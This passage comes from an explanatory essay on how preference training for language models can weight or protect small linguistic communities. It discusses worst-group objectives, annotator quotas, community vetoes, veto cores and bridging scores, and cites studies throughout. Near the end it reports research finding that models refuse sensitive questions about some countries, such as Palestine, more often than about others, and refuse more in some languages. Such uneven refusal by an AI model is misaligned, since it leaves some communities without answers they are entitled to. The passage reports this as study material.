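$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g}\alpha_g L_g(\pi),\qquad \alpha_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\alpha_g=1$$

The weights α change during training. In a simplified version, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by *e* raised to the group's current penalty, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the four communities start at 25% each, and D has a penalty of 1.2 while the others each have a penalty of 0.6. After one step, D's weight is 38%. If the model's predictions for D improve, later steps shift weight towards whichever group then has the highest penalty.

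Ramesh and colleagues compared this adaptive method with equal weighting, which uses fixed weights to cancel out differences in group size. In simulations where one group's preferences were harder to learn, equal weighting wasn't enough and the adaptive method did better. They also trained Google's Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and improved the results for the worst-served country. The two countries initially served worst appear to be Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five, so a shortage of judgments cannot be the whole explanation. However, every prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each one, and the test avoided the hardest conflict, in which the model must choose between them. The method offered little advantage when groups were equally large and equally hard to learn.

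### What later work found

The worst-off rule can only protect a group whose preferences the reward model has learned correctly. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority needed to supply roughly 20% of the data before its results approached the majority's. C and D would both fall below 20% in a proportional pool, while equal allocation gives every community 25%. The threshold comes from one experiment, and the number of judgments probably matters more than the share. Even so, the result shows that a developer cannot protect D by recruiting only a few of its members and relying on the training objective.

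Their remedy is to learn what the groups have in common. Data from every group train a shared layer of the reward model, and each group's own data determine only how much weight that group puts on the shared features. The theoretical bound on the error then shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size instead of the group's. For D, with 60 of 2,000 annotators, this could make the bound almost six times smaller. In a film-review test where the minority supplied 1% of the data, the minority's average score rose from 0.590 to 0.687, against 0.808 for a model trained on its true preferences. On school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted longer explanations, sharing more than doubled the score when the minority supplied 5% of the data. But sharing can blur real differences once a group has enough data of its own, and separate reward models did better when the minority supplied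 15% or 20%.

*MPO* (2025) lists more practical problems: balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and several reward models take more resources to train and run than one. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the worst-off objective can be too cautious, and offer a setting that moves it back towards the average.

Raising the minimum can still leave a group well below what a model could do for it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead compare every group with its own best option. Their algorithm trains one model that takes a user's groups as input and can respond accordingly. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, for groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They divided the satisfaction a group would get from its best fixed mix of coffees by what it actually got,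 so 1 means the model matched that mix. The worst-served group's ratio averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with random choice than with Nash learning, which learned what the whole population liked. The guarantee still depends on sample size. When the developer samples people in proportion to population, the main part of the error grows as the group's share shrinks, and is about 4.5 times larger for D than for A.

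Claims about worst-off groups also need careful checking, because the lowest of several noisy scores is very noisy. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied this in prompt optimization, which changes a model's instructions but not its training. On one test of toxic-comment detection, the best of 36 prompts improved the worst group's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, but chance alone would have produced 2.7. Worst-group scores can also understate gains. In a test covering six languages, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, initially the worst, by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so the reported worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not statistically significant. Reporting only the minimum would have hidden a real improvement for Amharic speakers.

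### How splitting a community changes its share

When every community has equal weight, the result depends heavily on how the communities are listed. If A's speakers persuade the developer that they form two dialect communities, there are five communities instead of four, and A's combined share rises from 25% to 40%. If both halves keep A's preferences, support for X falls from 65.5% to 60.4%. A would have to split into eight communities for Y to win.

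Linguistic criteria cannot determine how many communities to list, as Hindi and Urdu show. A single entry for Arabic would also give Moroccans and Iraqis one share between them, though their everyday speech differs greatly. Every community would have a reason to emphasize its own internal differences and deny those within neighbouring communities.

Near-copies of responses raise a similar problem, as when adding a clumsier copy of the duty answer made the original beat the compromise. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) builds on independence of clones, a condition Tideman proposed in 1987, under which adding near-copies of a candidate should not change the outcome. The equivalent for communities would be that dividing a group into parts with identical preferences changes nothing, which is true when communities are weighted by population but not when they are weighted equally.

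In theory, splitting a group doesn't affect the worst-off rule either, because two copies of the same group are equally satisfied and the minimum doesn't change. In practice, splitting leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the minimum noisier. When Marchenko and Somov divided one set of test examples into ten random groups, the number of significant improvements fell from 17 to none, although the prompts and the model's answers were the same. Splitting can also benefit a faction whose preferences differ from the rest of its group, because the rule then has to protect it separately. Brodkey and colleagues' method works better with long lists of groups because its error grows only with the logarithm of their number. Its groups can also overlap, so a bilingual person can belong to two.

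### Too few annotators

Meta's Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 annotators, which would be enough for seven communities at 500 people each. The world has more than 7,000 languages, so samples of that size for all of them would take over 3.5 million people. For a language with 20,000 speakers, 500 people is one speaker in 40, and the 20,000 includes children and people who cannot read the language or have no internet access.

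Asking a few people to do more work is a poor substitute. If five annotators from D each make 100 judgments, the dataset contains 500 judgments from D, but one person's answers tend to resemble one another. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent answers as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the total number of judgments, *m* is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With a correlation of 0.2, those 500 judgments are worth about 24.

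Developers can also fill the gap with an AI judge, and in a language with plenty of text this can work well. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three native Chinese speakers and GPT-4 compare 300 pairs of Chinese responses. GPT-4 agreed with the individual speakers 79% to 89% of the time, while the speakers agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time. All three speakers were doctoral students with interests in computer science, and GPT-4 had scored the responses on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. The result is weak evidence of how well an AI judge would handle questions about family duty, or languages with less text.

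*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers a wider range of languages. Native speakers and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash marked the phrases in which chatbots corrected or affirmed a user's mistake. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was as follows.

| Language | Two native speakers | Native speakers and AI |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 |
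| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The AI judge did worst in Yoruba, where the native speakers agreed most. Part of that gap may come from the method, since annotators in the other languages started with suggested labels based on an English translation, which would push their answers closer together. The translations also caused problems. For example, both German annotators rejected labels that treated the German words for "vivid" and "practical" as praise.

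Judgments about acceptable behaviour are harder still. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked five people in each of 12 countries whether an AI in a short scene showed faults such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. The majority answer was the same in every country for only one of 11 questions. For four questions, the majority said "yes" in some countries and "no" in others. The AI judge that the team chose for its main study matched the local majority 67.7% of the time. Five people are too few to represent a country, and the study was entirely in English, but these results still count against using one AI judge for everybody.

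Replacing D's missing annotators with predictions would therefore give D its 500 places only nominally, because the predictions would come from a model trained mostly on other communities. A better option is to save human judgments for the people whose preferences the AI predicts worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with AI labels for everyone and uses other models to estimate where those labels are wrong. It then collects human labels where a correction would help most, with extra priority for people whose preferences the data represent badly. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained model achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that human labels for every comparison would have brought.

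Ding and colleagues also measured the effects of favouring one group. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the population improved the accuracy of that group's data by nine to ten percentage points. It also used more than a third of the labelling budget and made the data less accurate on average. Adding a strong priority for poorly represented people cut the favoured group's gain to about four points and the average loss to 0.2 points or less. The people in these experiments were synthetic personas. With a real small community, all the models might make the same mistake, and the method would then not ask anyone for a label.

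### Between equal and proportional

Several formulas give small communities more than their population share without giving every community an equal share. The table applies two of them, along with the two extremes, to the pool of 2,000. The last column shows A's share of places before and after it splits in half.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | D's margin | National margin | A's share if it splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
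| Population | 1,200 | 500 | 240 | 60 | 12.7 | 2.2 | 60% → 60% |
| 200 each, the rest by population | 920 | 500 | 344 | 236 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 46% → 50% |
| Square root of population | 863 | 557 | 386 | 193 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 43% → 52% |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 25% → 40% |

Either compromise makes estimates for the smaller communities more precise with little loss of precision in the national estimate. A floor of 200 halves D's margin of error and adds only about a tenth of a point to the national margin. The square root does nearly as well for D and better for C, but it rewards splitting communities more than the floor does.

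Ethiopia's constitution combines a floor with seats allocated by population. Every recognized nation, nationality or people has at least one member in the House of the Federation, the upper house, and another for each million of its population. In a country of 20 million people, communities A, B, C and D would get 13, six, three and one seats, so D would have 4% of the house. In a country of four million, they would get three, two, one and one, and D would have 14%. The larger the floor is relative to the places allocated by population, the more it raises a small community's share. A developer makes the same decision about relative size when choosing between a floor of 20 annotators per community and one of 200.

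The European Parliament follows a looser principle called degressive proportionality. A larger country never has fewer seats than a smaller one, but each of its members represents more people. The treaties set a minimum of six seats and a maximum of 96, and governments negotiate the numbers in between. Germany has 96 seats and Malta has six, so a German member represents about nine times as many people as a Maltese one. The floor, the square root and even equal allocation all satisfy this principle, so it rules out only one of the four rules in the table, strict proportionality.

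The British scientist Lionel Penrose published a theoretical argument for square-root weights in 1946. Suppose each community votes internally and then casts its whole weight for the winning side. If people vote independently and both sides are equally likely to win, the chance that one person's vote decides the internal result is inversely proportional to the square root of the community's size. Weighting communities by the square root of their population therefore gives everyone roughly the same influence. This could suit a system in which each community has its own reward model and the models vote as blocs. The argument doesn't justify square-root weights when a developer pools individual judgments, because each person's influence is then the community's weight divided by its number of members, and only weights proportional to population make that equal.

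A developer can recruit by either formula and still weight the judgments by population, which leaves support for X at 49.3%. If recruitment places also determine weight, support rises to about 56% under both formulas, and X wins.

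## The case for giving communities a veto

Weighting changes how much a community's preferences count, but the community can still be outvoted on the matters it cares about most. Suppose a chatbot can tell a joke in two ways, and one of them uses a word that people in D know as a slur. Nobody in D prefers that version, but 70% of people in the other communities do, because they find it funnier and have never come across the word. That version gets 67.9% support when the communities are weighted by population, and still gets 52.5% when all four are weighted equally.

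In reward training, both results look like ordinary disagreement, because a deep insult counts no more than a mild preference for a different punchline. Training for the worst-off group could protect D, but it would apply to every question, including many that D hardly cares about. With a veto, D would step in only where it chose to. D would also decide for itself what counts as an injury, which matters because outsiders guess badly. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), models systematically mispredict the preferences of minority annotators even when they capture the majority's, so a developer who screens for insults with such a model will miss some.

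Supporters of a veto can also appeal to consent. A hospital may not enrol a patient in a trial just because most other patients would benefit. On this view, a company may not use what a community holds in common, such as its sacred stories, just because most users would like the result. The comparison is imperfect because a patient decides only for themselves, while a community's refusal also binds members who would have agreed.

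### What a community could block, and how

Before any data exist, a community could refuse to let a developer record its speakers or recruit them as annotators. Later, it could object to an annotation guideline, such as a rule to mark down answers that defer to parents. It could also object to the finished model's behavior, such as its use of a slur.

Guidelines are the easiest of these to control, because people can read the wording and propose changes, but they determine only part of what a model does. A veto over the model's behaviour would cover what users experience directly, but it is hard to enforce. The developer has to turn "don't mock our accent" into a test, and a model that passes may still mock the accent in some other way.

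The veto can also take several forms, all of which parliaments have tried. An absolute block is final. A rule of mutual consent requires a majority within each community, much as Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, shows a note only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. A delaying veto makes the developer wait, answer the objection and decide again. It cannot stop a determined developer, but it places little burden on the other communities. It also suits harms caused by ignorance, like the slur, because many developers would change course once somebody told them.

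The outcome depends heavily on what share of a community must object. When a simple majority was enough to block, the ageing-parents question ended in deadlock. If blocking takes two thirds of a community, A cannot block X, because only 60% of its members oppose it. C and D can still block Y, so the model adopts X. The outcome also depends on recruitment, because in a proportional pool of 100 people, two of D's three annotators could exercise the veto for the whole community.

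### Te Hiku Media and control over language data

The clearest working example of a community veto concerns speech recordings. Te Hiku Media, a small non-profit broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, used language data it had collected itself to build software that transcribes spoken Māori. Technology companies then tried to buy the rights, and Te Hiku refused, as Gazibara recounts in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku recalled that an earlier generation was beaten for speaking Māori, and said companies now "want to sell our language back to us as a service".

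Te Hiku shares its tools, but on its own terms. Kukutai (2024), writing in *Science*, describes its *kaitiakitanga*, or stewardship, licences, under which anyone who wants access to its speech-processing interface must sign a legally binding agreement. The licence forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori language material, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control their own data. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports that the licence also covers partnerships with outside agencies. Te Hiku is building a platform called Papa Reo, which Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes as a way for smaller Indigenous communities to make their own speech tools and keep control of their data.

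The arrangement used for these recordings could also work for preference data. A community organisation could recruit annotators itself, keep their judgments, and license those judgments to a developer for a named model and purpose. The developer would get better data than it could collect alone, and the organisation could withhold the next batch if the developer broke the terms.

Te Hiku can refuse because it holds the recordings, but that does not let it stop companies from copying Māori text from the web or paying Māori speakers on crowdwork platforms to compare chatbot replies. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who objects to AI systems that extract Indigenous knowledge without consent and wants Māori to keep control of the data.

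A refusal also raises the question of who speaks for a community. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, notes that Te Hiku belongs collectively to five *iwi*, or tribes. Other iwi might decide differently. Refusing has a drawback too, because a chatbot whose maker has no agreement with Māori speakers may still answer in Māori. It will have learned from whatever text the company could find, with no Māori judgments to correct it.

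### Limiting vetoes so that something survives

Unlimited vetoes can leave no option when communities have opposite preferences. Suppose a developer will adopt one of 100 drafts of a guideline on judging answers about family duty. If communities A and D rank the drafts in opposite orders and each vetoes the half it likes less, no draft remains.

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out how much blocking power groups can have without this happening. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give his formula for the number of options that a group *T* can block:

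$$v(T) = \left\lceil m\,\frac{|T|}{n} \right\rceil - 1$$

Here *m* is the number of options, |*T*|/*n* is the group's share of the population, and the brackets mean rounding up. A group blocks an option if every member prefers the same *m* − *v*(*T*) other options to it. The *proportional veto core* is the set of options that no group blocks. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option.

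If each community is unanimous, A can block its worst 59 drafts, B its worst 24, C its worst 11 and D its worst two. Acting separately, they can block at most 96, so at least four survive. Without the "minus one" in the formula, the numbers would be 60, 25, 12 and 3, and the communities could block every draft. Groups that agree can also combine their votes. A and B together can block 84 drafts, one more than they could separately, and if the whole country ranked the drafts identically, it could block all but its favourite.

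Ianovski and Kondratev compare proportional vetoes with majority rule in an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and forty rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority vote picks *a*, which forty people like least. With proportional vetoes, the forty block *a*, the sixty block *c*, and *b* wins. They don't think this is always better. It makes sense for choosing a meeting time or settling an armed dispute, but a president whom 60% of the public would rather replace might achieve very little.

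The core is not defined in terms of language, so any group whose members share an objection can use its blocking power, including parents or nurses drawn from all four communities. This makes it similar to liberal power-sharing and avoids arguments about whether Hindi and Urdu speakers are one community or two.

It also gives small groups very little power. D can't block anything until the list contains at least 34 options, so it has no veto when the only options are X and Y. With 100 drafts, D can block an insult that appears in one or two of them. If ten drafts contain the insult, D needs enough allies to form a group of more than 10% of the population.

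### Changing who can block, and what

*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) uses a general form of the proportional veto core in which each voter and each option has an adjustable weight. If a developer gave each of the four communities the same total weight, each could block 24 drafts, up from two for D and down from 59 for A. At least four drafts would still survive if each community acted alone. But equal weights bring back the incentive to split, because if A's speakers registered as two communities, together they could block 39 drafts instead of 24.

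The weights on the options matter as much. In *k-Approval Veto* (2025), an option's weight depends on how many people place it among their top *k* choices, and a group needs less agreement to block its rivals when its favourites have more weight. Setting *k* = 1 gives simple majority rule, so a unanimous A could block every draft except its favourite. Setting *k* to the full length of the list gives Moulin's core again. At the majority end of this range, the method can declare a tie between two options even when everyone prefers the same one. Rossi fixes this by adding a tiny weight to every option, which eliminates the unanimously worse one.

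When a model offers several responses in order, a group may care about how high each one appears. Micha and Kizilkaya give each group its full power to block responses from first place, and steadily less power over lower places. In a ranking of all 100 drafts, if the members of group D all agreed, they could keep their least favourite out of the first 67 places and the next worst out of the first 34. A stronger version also limits how many of the drafts a group dislikes can appear near the top.

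Annotators usually have to follow every guideline in a code. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) contrasts choosing dishes for a buffet with choosing ten binding rules for supervising doctoral students in a university department. People at a buffet can ignore the dishes they dislike, so it is enough that everyone finds something they enjoy. Members of the department must follow all ten rules, so a few favourites don't compensate a group for several it cannot accept.

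Aziz and colleagues' version of the core limits how many disliked rules each group must accept. A developer could build a code that satisfies it by choosing one rule from Moulin's core, removing that rule from the list of candidates, and repeating. Checking whether someone else's code satisfies it is much harder, and no known method does so quickly in every case.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) extends vetoes to policies, which are complete descriptions of how a system acts in every situation. Policies can't be counted one by one, so the method measures the volume of the space of possible policies and lets 3% of people block roughly 3% of it. It uses only the order in which people rank policies, so doubling every number in one person's reward function has no effect, although it would shift an average of rewards.

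### When a model can write endless alternatives

A language model can produce another hundred drafts in minutes, so a veto over a fixed number of drafts soon loses its meaning. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, count probability instead. They fix a source of statements, such as a language model with a given prompt. A group *T* blocks a statement if all its members prefer some set *S* of other statements to it, and

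$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon$$

where μ(*S*) is the probability that the source produces a statement in *S*, and ε is a small allowance. With ε at 0.01, D can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives, and that set makes up more than 98% of what the source writes. The allowance is necessary because an endless supply may contain no unblocked statement. If everyone prefers each statement to the one before it, a better one always exists.

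Chooi and colleagues find an unblocked statement by drawing a batch from the source, then repeatedly picking a new person at random and removing the statement that person likes least, until one remains. The batch size grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on population size. They also prove that no method can do this with substantially fewer statements or questions in the worst case.

For a community as small as D, the guarantee requires a lot of data, because an ε of 0.03 or more would cancel its veto. At an ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.5 million statements and as many questions asking "which of these do you like least?" No annotator could pick a least favorite from a million statements, and breaking all the questions into pairwise comparisons would take more than a trillion comparisons.

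Far smaller samples worked well in the experiments. For each of six US political topics, a GPT model played 100 personas, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 personas and 20 statements. Chooi and colleagues scored each winner by the smallest ε at which no group in the full set could block it, so zero is the best score. Under the veto rule they tested, all voters wear down their least favourite remaining statement at the same speed until only one statement is left.

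On abortion, the veto rule had an average score of 0.0008 (lower is better), and a Borda count had 0.0075. A plurality vote, which counts only first choices, scored 0.0865, worse than the 0.0609 for a statement picked at random. The Borda count came second on every topic. Since standard reward training approximates a Borda count, it may already avoid many statements that a sizeable group would block, but it doesn't guarantee this.

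Chooi and colleagues also asked the GPT model to write a common-ground statement itself and then repeated the test with conservative personas only. The scores for abortion were as follows.

| Method | All personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT's own statement, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT's own statement, given descriptions of 20 personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
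| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The model's idea of a compromise suited the general population but failed badly for a group that differed from it. Giving the model descriptions of the people involved helped, but much less than letting those people strike statements out. The personas were all American and simulated by the same company's models, so the test shows how the rules behave but not what any real community would block.

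This approach depends on who supplies the statements. Chooi and colleagues imagine a source that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. A minority with slightly more than 1% of the population can block the insult. They contrast this with the Schulze rule, which Google DeepMind's Habermas machine uses to choose among statements it drafts for a group. That rule ignores duplicates, so 99 interchangeable neutral summaries count as one, and a slight majority that prefers the insult can make it win. Ignoring duplicates helped when someone added a clumsy copy of the duty answer, but here it removes the evidence that the insult is a fringe option.

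If the source wrote the insult 10% of the time, D could no longer block it. A developer who controls the prompt therefore controls how effective the veto is. Chooi and colleagues say the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest using either a model without later tuning or statements written from the viewpoint of randomly drawn members of the population. With the second option, 60% of the drafts would come from A's members and 3% from D's, so population shares would affect which statements are proposed as well as which groups can block them.

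### Counting approval as well as rankings

Moulin's core uses only rankings, so a group can block a draft that its members find acceptable merely because they like most of the others more. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, therefore ask people which options they could accept, as well as how they rank them. They aim to find every option that society can consent to, which might be all of them or none. In the basic version, the *disapproval veto core*, a group has the same blocking power as in Moulin's, but only over options that all its members find unacceptable.

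That protects minorities but lets through options that hardly anyone wants, if the objectors don't rank them similarly enough to form a group. The *approval-weighted veto core* corrects this by comparing the objectors with the people who approve of the option. A group *S* that disapproves of option *c* blocks it if

$$\frac{|S|}{s_c} > 1 - \mu(B_S(c))$$

where $s_c$ is the number of people who approve of *c*, and $\mu(B_S(c))$ is the share of all options that everyone in *S* prefers to it. The fewer people approve of an option, the easier it is to block. The table shows how many of the 100 drafts each unanimous community could block under three versions, with the approval-weighted figures assuming that everyone outside the community approves.

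| Community | Moulin's core | Equal weight for each community | Approval-weighted core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | 59 | 24 | any it disapproves of |
| B (25%) | 24 | 24 | 33 |
| C (12%) | 11 | 24 | 13 |
| D (3%) | 2 | 24 | 3 |

If only 60% of the country approved of a draft, D could block it if D ranked it among the four worst. The approval-weighted core gives most of its extra power to large groups, because it also rules out anything that more than half the population disapproves of. A small community gains much more from equal weights.

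Dong and colleagues tried the rules on CoVal, a dataset of 319 cases in which annotators ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could flag any as unacceptable. The rule that accepts every majority-approved response failed their test of minority protection in 50 cases. The disapproval veto core passed that test every time, but in 52 cases it accepted a response that fewer than half the annotators approved of. The approval-weighted version avoided both failures in every case.

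In 175 of the cases, at least one response had everyone's approval, so a developer could often have avoided the conflict. With only four responses, a group also needs more than a quarter of the annotators to block even one. The 50 failures therefore involve large minorities and are weak evidence about a community of D's size.

### What happens when nothing passes

Moulin showed that proportional power is the most that groups can have without the risk that together they block every option. The approval-weighted core, absolute vetoes and mutual consent all exceed that limit, so each needs a default for when nobody agrees. The main objection to vetoes is that they favour whoever likes that default. If the model already gives Y in 80% of its answers about ageing parents, A loses little by blocking X and has no reason to negotiate. C and D suffer most of the harm from the deadlock.

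Models refuse questions about some communities more often than others, so refusing to answer may not be neutral. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, put survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as religious tolerance and gender equality, and 12.4% of harmless ones. Models refused sensitive questions most often for Palestine (35.2%), although the answers they did give matched Palestinian opinion better than any other country's. Only 29 questions counted as sensitive, so the country figures are based on a narrow set of subjects.

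Whether a chatbot refuses can also depend on the language of the request. *PowerBench* (2026), which tested requests for help with shifting power, found that each model tended to refuse requests in the same languages more often across different types of request. The favoured languages differed between models, so the biases cancelled out on average, but someone who uses only one chatbot is still exposed to its bias. One side may also want the chatbot to stay silent. If A's government once drove D's speakers off their land, A's members could block every account that mentions it, and a chatbot that refuses by default would then not discuss it.

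Falling back on the model as it was before preference training has a similar problem. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that training on example answers tends to fit majority behaviour too closely. The resulting model is then the reference for the next stage, where the usual penalty discourages departures from it. The paper addresses this by building separate reference models for majority and minority users. With a community veto, that would give each community a different fallback, so there would be no common answer to return to.

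The developer could instead decide whenever the communities fail to agree. This would be quick and would leave someone responsible for the result. But the developer would gain power from every disagreement, and if it also wrote the proposals, it could offer drafts that the communities were sure to block.

Dennis Mueller's *voting by veto*, from 1978, suggests a better arrangement. Each voter proposes one option, and the status quo is added to the list. Voters then take turns striking off the option they like least. Because there is one more option than there are voters, exactly one survives, and as Ianovski and Kondratev note, nobody ends up with their worst outcome. The order of turns can change the result, so later versions let everyone strike at once. The status quo has no special protection, because any voter can remove it.

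A developer could likewise include a refusal, the untuned model's answer and its own preferred wording among the 100 drafts, and let communities block them like any other. Under Moulin's limits at least one draft always remains, so the developer needs no separate default. If D's greatest fear were that the model wouldn't answer, it could use one of its two blocks on the refusal. This approach doesn't work for a veto over data collection, where the only options may be to hand over the recordings or keep them. If the community keeps them, the default is a model trained without them.

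## The case against fixed community shares

Some critics reject population shares, equal shares and community vetoes because all three usually require someone to list the communities in advance. These critics would instead derive the groups from people's judgments, or reward answers that several groups support. They also worry that fixed shares harden the divisions they are meant to manage. Other critics question whether the communities need a common answer, since a developer could give each one its own version of the model.

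### Rewarding support across groups

Centripetalism is the best-known political alternative to Lijphart's power-sharing. Donald Horowitz (2014) explains in *Ethnic Power Sharing* that centripetalists keep majority rule but try to change who makes up the majority. They want politicians to need votes from outside their own group, so that moderates from different groups have a reason to compromise and form a coalition before the election. Horowitz expects ethnic parties to exist under either system, but centripetalists would make them compete for one another's voters instead of guaranteeing them a share of power, as Lijphart's followers would.

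Horowitz prefers the alternative vote. Voters rank the candidates, and if nobody has a majority of first choices, the last-placed candidate drops out and that candidate's votes pass to those voters' next choices. In the earlier example about ageing parents, 45% of people put duty first, 30% the compromise and 25% the user's own wishes. "Own wishes" drops out, its supporters' votes go to the compromise, and the compromise wins with 55%. But a compromise needs enough first choices to avoid being eliminated. If only 20% had put it first and 35% had put own wishes first, the compromise would have dropped out and duty would have won.

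Nigeria's presidential elections create a different incentive. To win outright, a candidate needs the most votes and at least a quarter of the votes in two-thirds of the states. If a developer treated the four communities like states, a response would need 25% support in three of them. Y has the most support overall, slightly ahead of X, but reaches 25% only in A and B, while X reaches it in all four. Neither wins, so the developer has a reason to look for a third response.

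The Swiss canton of Bern reserves one seat in its government for a French speaker from the Bernese Jura but also takes candidates' wider support into account, as Bogaards describes in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism* (2019). Since 1994 the canton has scored candidates for the seat by the geometric mean of their vote share in the Jura and their share in the whole canton. A candidate with 80% in the Jura and 20% in the canton scores 40% and loses to one with 45% in both.

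These incentives work only in some conditions. The alternative vote encourages cooperation only where groups share electoral districts, and Bogaards calls the overall record of such systems mixed. Horowitz's main example is Malaysia, where Malay, Chinese and Indian parties began pooling votes before independence because the leading Malay party faced a Malay rival and needed Chinese support. The Malay side of the coalition later influenced the drawing of districts to give Malay voters more weight, and the minorities lost much of their say. A community like D, with 3% of the population, would be weak from the start because other groups would seldom need its support to form a majority.

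### Bridging scores

A politician can change position to win new voters. A language model in training can do something similar if its reward depends on approval from people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes already calculates a score of this kind, known as a bridging score. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain how it finds opposing camps from ratings alone. The system predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

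$$\hat r(u,n)=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

where μ is a baseline, $i_u$ is how generous the user tends to be, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a line. The product $f_u f_n$ captures approval that comes from being on the same side. The approval that remains goes into $i_n$, and the publication rule uses that number.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp. They rate a partisan note 0.9 out of 1 and the other camp rates it 0.1, so it averages 0.74. Both camps rate a second note 0.7, so the partisan note has the higher average. If the camps are at +1 and −1 on the line and we ignore the other terms, the model splits the partisan note's ratings into 0.5 of general approval and 0.4 of partisanship. The second note has 0.7 of general approval, so the model ranks it higher.

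This protects the smaller camp without naming it, but only if the line captures the disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, but a model with one line records them only as less helpful, not as supported by one camp. Such a model could likewise record D's objection to a slur only as a slightly lower rating from the public as a whole.

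Small languages also lack raters. Of the 2.33 million notes in the analysis, 1,921 were in Greek script. They received a median of 19 ratings each, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.68%, so the shortage of raters explains most of the gap.

Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, found that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had none rated helpful, although X uses special algorithms for smaller groups. Chance accounts for part of this, because many of those languages had ten notes or fewer. If about 8% of notes are rated helpful, as they are in general, a language with ten notes would have none rated helpful more than 40% of the time.

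Community Notes can also leave a post without a note when none wins broad support, but a chatbot would need a default, as it would under a veto.

### Finding groups in the judgments

Other methods look for groups in the preference data. MaxMin-RLHF can assign each annotator to a cluster, while *PAL* (2024) learns a few typical viewpoints and treats each annotator as a weighted mix of them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) similarly builds a reward model for each person from shared components, then uses these personal models as a jury. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions that split roughly as people do. If 30% of annotators prefer one response to another, roughly 30% of the reward functions should score it higher.

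Population-proportional alignment and the proportional veto core don't require anyone to identify groups, because their guarantees apply to any set of people who share the relevant preferences.

Some evidence suggests that familiar demographic categories miss important disagreements. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped annotators by how they judged tweets for sexism. In the English data, group membership was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Quotas for any one of those traits would therefore not have ensured a balance of views. The analysis did not test first language.

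However, inferred groups may have little to do with values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to sort the reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. An algorithm that clusters such choices could separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones.

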